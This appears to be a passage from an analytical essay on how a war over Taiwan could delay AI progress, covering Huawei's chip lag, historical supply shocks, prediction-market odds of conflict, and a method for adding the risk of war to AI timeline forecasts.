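Its AI chips are less far behind. Huawei's best chip in 2026 has about half the computing power of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei to approach Nvidia's B200, a late-2024 chip, in late 2028. Somala and Bye conclude in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (2026) that Huawei will probably stay around four years behind until 2030. Huawei makes up for some of the weakness of its manufacturing process with larger packages and designs suited to low-precision number formats, which fits the earlier evidence that much of the progress in AI chips comes from design.

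The lost-years representation predicts a steady four-year lag, but the gap in computing power is growing. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that the best US chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's and will be 17 times as powerful by 2027. The lag can stay at four years while this gap grows if Nvidia's chips are improving faster than before. A four-year lag means a fivefold gap if the leader's chips become 1.5 times as powerful each year, and about a 17-fold gap if their power doubles each year.

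Some people expect Huawei to catch up. Hutcheson (2025), in *Huawei announces 5nm*, calculated that it would do so by 2031 if it kept gaining three months with each process generation. The calculation assumed that Huawei had reached 5-nanometre technology, but the density measured a year later was still closer to that of 7-nanometre technology. Huawei plans to narrow the gap with TSMC by an unusual route, stacking layers of transistors, and Fortune (2026) reported in May that it was unclear whether this would work. Huawei counts all the layers when measuring density, and Ahmad and Wagner point out that, by this measure, an AMD chip from 2026 is already denser than what Huawei plans for 2031.

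Quantity is a bigger problem for Huawei than quality. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia will make the equivalent of 23 million. Even Huawei's total depends on smuggling and on memory that Chinese companies stockpiled before export controls tightened. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei would make around 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, while Nvidia's output would approach 100 million. Huawei also has to compete for SMIC's scarce capacity, which 15 Chinese chipmakers are seeking (Liang and Li, 2026, *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*).

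### The cases by shape

| Shape | Case | Supply lost | How long supply was down | Prices and price-performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short halt, then full recovery | Taiwan earthquake, 1999 | Nearly all of TSMC's output at first | About a week | No clear figures |
| Price spike that outlasted its cause | Resin plant explosion, 1993 | At least 60% of one packaging resin | Alternatives identified within a week | Memory price more than doubled, and the shortage lasted until the end of 1995 |
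| Catch-up in quantity, level drop in price-performance, then slower growth | Thai floods, 2011 | 29% of disk shipments | About 11 months | Old price back after 2–3 years, old trend not regained by 2017 |
| Demand above supply, then a return to normal | Chip shortage, 2020–2023 | About 20% short, with output rising | No overall fall | No lasting break for AI chips |
| Not yet clear | Memory shortage, 2025–2026 | None so far, with shipments up 4% | No overall fall | Price up about 4.5-fold in a year |
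| Lost years in chip performance, slower growth in output | Huawei after 2020 | Access to TSMC and EUV | Three years without its own new flagship phone chips | About four years behind, with no sign of catching up |

### What carries over to a larger shock?

All of these shocks were much smaller than the loss of Taiwan would be. If disk shipments recovered steadily after the floods, the world lost less than two months of disk production. Losing 60% of AI chip output for three years would amount to losing almost 22 months of production at the pre-shock rate, and a war in the next year or two could remove more than 60%.

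The quick recoveries also depended on things that a war might destroy. After the 1999 earthquake, TSMC still had its engineers, tools and suppliers, and needed little more than electricity. Disk makers had plants in other countries that kept running. In several cases inventory or spare capacity covered part of the loss, but TSMC's newest fabs are already full, and its rivals could replace only a small part of their output. The earthquake is therefore a fair guide to how soon intact fabs could restart after a blockade, but not to how long it would take to replace destroyed ones.

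The slow return of prices is more likely to recur after a loss of chip factories, because it happened even when most of the industry survived. If AI price-performance stalled for two years, as it did for disks, while budgets kept growing as planned, each dollar would buy only 45% as much compute as expected (1/1.49²). That reduction is nearly as large as the 60% loss in the running example. Even if price-performance then resumed growing at its old rate, distant milestones would arrive about a year late.

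Dependence on a single part should matter even more after the loss of Taiwan. A lack of parts from Thailand probably reduced disk production in other countries, and a shortage of memory limits how many AI chips Huawei can make. Packaging could be the bottleneck for the fabs that survive a war.

The disk case also shows how a shock can be blamed for a slowdown that had already begun. AI chip sales have been growing more slowly since 2023, so a forecaster looking back after a war could make the same mistake. The forecaster could reduce this risk by comparing growth after the war with the growth that forecasters expected just before it.

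Huawei's four years probably overstate how far the rest of the world would fall behind. Samsung and Intel already have EUV machines, which are better than SMIC's, and trail TSMC by only about one generation. But Huawei had advantages they might lack after a war. TSMC kept showing which techniques worked, and foreign suppliers still made the parts that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. Samsung and Intel would have no leader to follow if TSMC and its engineers were gone.

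## What delays have forecasters given for a Taiwan conflict?

Few forecasters have estimated how long a war over Taiwan would delay AI, and their estimates range from a few months to "many years". Most leave the war out of their forecast dates. A forecaster can account for it by multiplying the delay by the chance that a war starts before AI reaches the milestone. A 20% chance of a three-year delay moves the average date by at most 0.6 years, or about seven months. If the milestone is likely to arrive around mid-2028, the average moves by about three months.

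### A 30% chance of missing the deadline

In their 2023 contest essay, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders estimated a 0.4% chance that AI would be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. They got this figure by multiplying the probabilities of ten necessary conditions. After three years of rapid progress, it looks far too low, but the essay is still one of the few forecasts that quantify the risk from war.

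Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 40% chance of a severe war by 2042 and a 75% chance that such a war would push AI past the deadline, for a 30% chance of derailment. Most of the 40% came from Taiwan. Six superforecasters (people with very good records in forecasting tournaments) had put the chance of a deadly conflict there at 14% over five years, which becomes 36% over 15 years if the yearly risk stays constant. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders then raised their overall figure because a country that saw a rival close to powerful AI would have more reason to attack.

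The essay seems to describe the loss as lost years, but it doesn't give a number. It predicts that Taiwan's output for AI will fall drastically "for many years". To convert the 75% into a delay, a reader has to assume when AI would otherwise have arrived. If the possible dates are spread evenly over the ten years before the deadline, and the war comes before all of them, a delay of 7.5 years pushes 75% of them past the deadline. If they are spread evenly over only the last five years, a delay of 3.75 years is enough.

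The essay also uses a single probability for different kinds of damage. Sabotage of the fabs would remove output. A peaceful takeover that scared investors away from new Taiwanese fabs would slow growth instead. If China kept the fabs running for its own customers, only Western developers would lose compute. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cut the chance of derailment to 10% for 2100, because over so long a period only a lasting inability to build AI would matter, so they mostly expected a temporary setback.

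In an online exchange about the essay, a critic objected that Samsung was only about one generation behind TSMC and Intel about two, and that Nvidia had recently used Samsung. The two replied that they expected a delay of a handful of years and did not think AI would be impossible without TSMC. Nvidia would have to secure capacity at Samsung, adapt its designs, make new masks (the stencils that print a chip's pattern) and fix early yield problems. Chipmakers would then need to build new fabs for the rest of TSMC's former orders. They added that by 2035 Nvidia might already dominate production at Samsung as well as TSMC, and so have nowhere else to move its orders.

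The critic was right about the technology, but the reply was right that having technology close to TSMC's doesn't give Samsung and Intel its production volume. The reply also suggested that a delay of a few years might have only a 50% chance of pushing AI past 2043. Using 50% instead of 75% lowers the chance of derailment from 30% to 20%, but raises the essay's total only from 0.40% to 0.46%.

### Forecasts without a war

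*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* criticizes most AI forecasts for assuming that a conflict with China would be about AI. In the original AI 2027 scenario, for example, China considers an invasion or blockade only in response to America's lead in compute. In another scenario, China does not blockade Taiwan until 2034, after US cyberattacks on Chinese AI development.

According to the post, China could easily attack earlier and for other reasons. The post argues that forecasters can leave such shocks out of a model but should say so and estimate how likely the shocks are. It gives no delay estimate of its own, only the 20 months and 15 years discussed earlier. Using either number as a delay would mean assuming lost years.

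Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project objected in the comments that the post made his timelines look longer than they were. The post now says only some of the AI 2027 forecasters have median dates for superintelligence in the 2030s. It also says its argument matters less to anyone confident that AI will take off before 2030.

The project has since answered part of the complaint. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says that its forecasts now assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Earlier supplementary materials had implied that the forecasts were adjusted for non-technical slowdowns, but some of the forecasters had assumed they were not. Readers can now add a delay for a war without counting it twice. The update doesn't estimate the probability of a war or the delay it would cause.

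### A war added to AI 2027

The most detailed attempt is *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, a 2025 post with a short program that models an invasion as an 18-fold level drop in new chip supply. The program can also simulate the leading American company merging with its rivals.

In the version where progress is proportional to compute, if an invasion happens in November 2026 and there is no merger, the company needs 33 months from May 2025 to complete 10^29 operations. Without a war, it would need about 28 months at the post's starting compute and growth rate. The invasion therefore delays this target by about five months, though it would eventually leave the company 2.4 years behind. The target is close enough that chips installed before the war perform more than 90% of the operations.

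With both a war and a merger, the company completes 3 × 10^29 operations in 41 months. It would have needed about 39 months with neither, and about 31 with a merger alone. The war therefore delays the company by about two months if the government would not otherwise have merged the companies, and by about ten if it would have. A second version of the program makes progress proportional to the square root of compute, which further reduces the effect of the lost compute.

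The post is mainly about who would win the race, and its assumptions are weaker on that question. It assumes that the leading Chinese company's compute would keep growing fivefold per year after the invasion, but *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* points out that China also depends on Taiwan for much of its compute.

### Could a war speed AI up?

Governments have often paid for technology in wartime that they wouldn't have paid for in peacetime. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* discusses what could happen if American or Chinese leaders realise during the conflict how important AI is. It predicts secret projects like the Manhattan Project, with little room for safety research. But it also predicts attacks on fabs and data centres, and says that enough mutual sabotage could delay AI significantly.

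Extra money alone wouldn't help much at first, but pooling existing chips could help one project immediately. For example, if a war removes 60% of chip output and the government gives the leading company 2.5 times the compute and supply it would otherwise have, the company's supply of new chips returns to the planned level (0.4 × 2.5 = 1) and its stock jumps from 100 units to 250. If its compute was growing at the rate in the running example, it would reach the near milestone 10½ months early and the far one a week early.

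After a 90% loss, the company would still reach the near milestone exactly on time with the same merger, but it would reach the far one 1.7 years late. A war could therefore speed up a near milestone that depends on one project's compute. However, the gain comes from the merger, which a government could order without a war.

### How likely is a war, and when?

When the LessWrong post appeared, the prediction market Manifold gave a 22% chance of an invasion by the end of 2027 and a 37% chance before 2030. Newer prices are lower. In summer 2026, Orrery's *Will China invade Taiwan by December 31, 2027?* showed a 13% chance on Polymarket, another prediction market. That spring, Manifold's *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?* stood at 32%.

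That Manifold question requires at least 1,000 Chinese military personnel on Taiwan aiming to take control of the main island, so a blockade alone wouldn't count. A blockade could stop chip exports, and forecasters consider it more likely than an invasion. In late 2025, the Metaculus page for *Chinese Invasion of Taiwan* (casens, 2022) listed a related forecast of 40% for a full-scale blockade before 2030 and 70% before 2035.

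Other forecasters see much less danger in the short run. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* (2025) reported a consensus probability of 1% for an invasion, blockade or attack on the main island within six months. If that risk stayed constant, the probability over four years would be only 8%. The 40% forecast for a blockade before 2030 implies about 12% a year. Either the two groups disagree strongly, or the group that gave 40% expects most of the danger to come later.

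Some recent assessments also put the danger later. The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026) reports that US officials consider an invasion before 2028 unlikely, partly because anti-corruption campaigns have hurt China's military readiness. China also hopes for a favourable result in Taiwan's 2028 election, and might consider force if the pro-independence party wins again. In *Taiwan Strait Threat Assessment* (2026), Hobepappel expects no attack in 2027 or 2028, and perhaps none in 2029.

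When a war starts matters as much as its total probability, because a war that starts after AI has reached a milestone can't delay that milestone. Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036*, a survey of nearly 450 experts, includes both an armed conflict over Taiwan and AI that matches human abilities among its scenarios for the next ten years. A forecaster also needs to know which would come first.

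### How to add the war to a forecast

For each year, the forecaster multiplies three numbers and then adds up the results:

expected delay = sum over years of (chance that the war starts that year × chance that the milestone is still ahead × delay)

The middle number can't exceed 100%, so with a 20% total chance of war and a three-year delay, the expected delay can't exceed 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 years.

Suppose first that the milestone would certainly arrive in 2030 without a war, and that any war would come before then. With the risk of war included, the milestone has an 80% chance of arriving in 2030 and a 20% chance of arriving in 2033. The average date moves by the full 0.6 years. The median doesn't move, because the milestone still has at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, but the date by which it has a 90% chance of arriving moves by three years. A forecaster who publishes only a median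 would therefore report no effect from the war.

Real forecasts are spread over many years. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" was mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030 (Kokotajlo 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). An automated coder is an AI so good at programming that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. A later update slightly shortened the project's timelines.

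To turn a median into a full forecast, assume that the milestone has the same chance of arriving each year if it hasn't arrived yet, starting in January 2027. This is cruder than the project's own distribution, but it has a similar long tail of late dates. Spread the 20% chance of war evenly over four years and use Kokotajlo's median:

| Year | Chance that the war starts | Chance that the milestone is still ahead at mid-year | Contribution to the expected delay |
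|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5% | 79% | 1.4 months |
| 2028 | 5% | 50% | 0.9 months |
| 2029 | 5% | 31% | 0.6 months |
| 2030 | 5% | 20% | 0.4 months |
| Total | 20% | | 3.3 months |

The effect on the rest of the forecast depends on whether the war is likely to come before or after the median date:

| Median without a war | When the war might start | Average date moves by | Median moves by | Date of 90% probability moves by |
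|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2028 | 2027–2030 | 3 months | 1 month | 11 months |
| Mid-2028 | 2029–2032 | 1 month | nothing | 6 months |
| Mid-2030 | 2027–2030 | 5 months | 5 months | 9 months |
| Mid-2030 | 2029–2032 | 3 months | less than 1 month | 9 months |

In three of the four rows, the median moves less than the average because in most cases a war has had little time to cause any delay by the median date. In the third row, most of the years with a high risk of war come before the median, so the median and the average move by about the same amount. The late tail grows in every row because it contains the cases where AI was already slow to arrive and a war then delayed it further.

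Market prices give a larger effect. If Polymarket's 13% applies to 2027 and the rest of Manifold's 32% is split evenly between 2028 and 2029, a three-year delay moves the average by about 6½ months for Kokotajlo's forecast and nine months for Lifland's. This split puts a lot of the risk in 2027, when US officials consider a conflict unlikely. If all 32% falls in 2028 and 2029 instead, the shift in Kokotajlo's forecast drops to less than five months.

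Forecasts should treat blockades separately from invasions and give them a shorter delay. A 40% chance of losing nine months of output to a blockade adds at most 3.6 months to the average delay, while a 32% chance of losing three years to an invasion adds at most 11½ months. A forecaster shouldn't simply add the two figures if the same conflict could begin as a blockade and end as an invasion.

### Why shorter timelines shrink the effect

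In April, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. If the risk of war is 5% in each year from 2027 to 2030, the expected delay falls from about 4½ months to just over three under Kokotajlo's medians, and from 5½ months to five under Lifland's. The delays shrink because the automated coder is more likely to arrive before a war, while the assumed probability and severity of the war stay the same.

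For forecasts that look only a few years ahead, uncertainty about AI can matter more than the risk of war. One AI Futures Project forecaster's model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, and the forecaster lowered this to 60% to allow for things the model might be missing. A 5% yearly risk of a war that causes a three-year delay would lower the 70% only to about 66%.

A fixed three-year delay also probably overstates the damage when the milestone is close, since even the permanent compute freeze in 2029 described earlier delays it by only about a year. It would be better to calculate a separate delay for each year a war might start, based on the compute the milestone still requires at that point.

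The calculation so far treats the war and AI progress as independent. Multiplying the two probabilities is reasonable if China would attack for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. If rapid progress makes an attack more likely, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected, wars will happen more often in futures where the milestone is close, and many will start too late to delay it by much. A forecaster who expects this link should directly estimate, for each year, the chance that a war starts that year and the milestone has not yet been reached.
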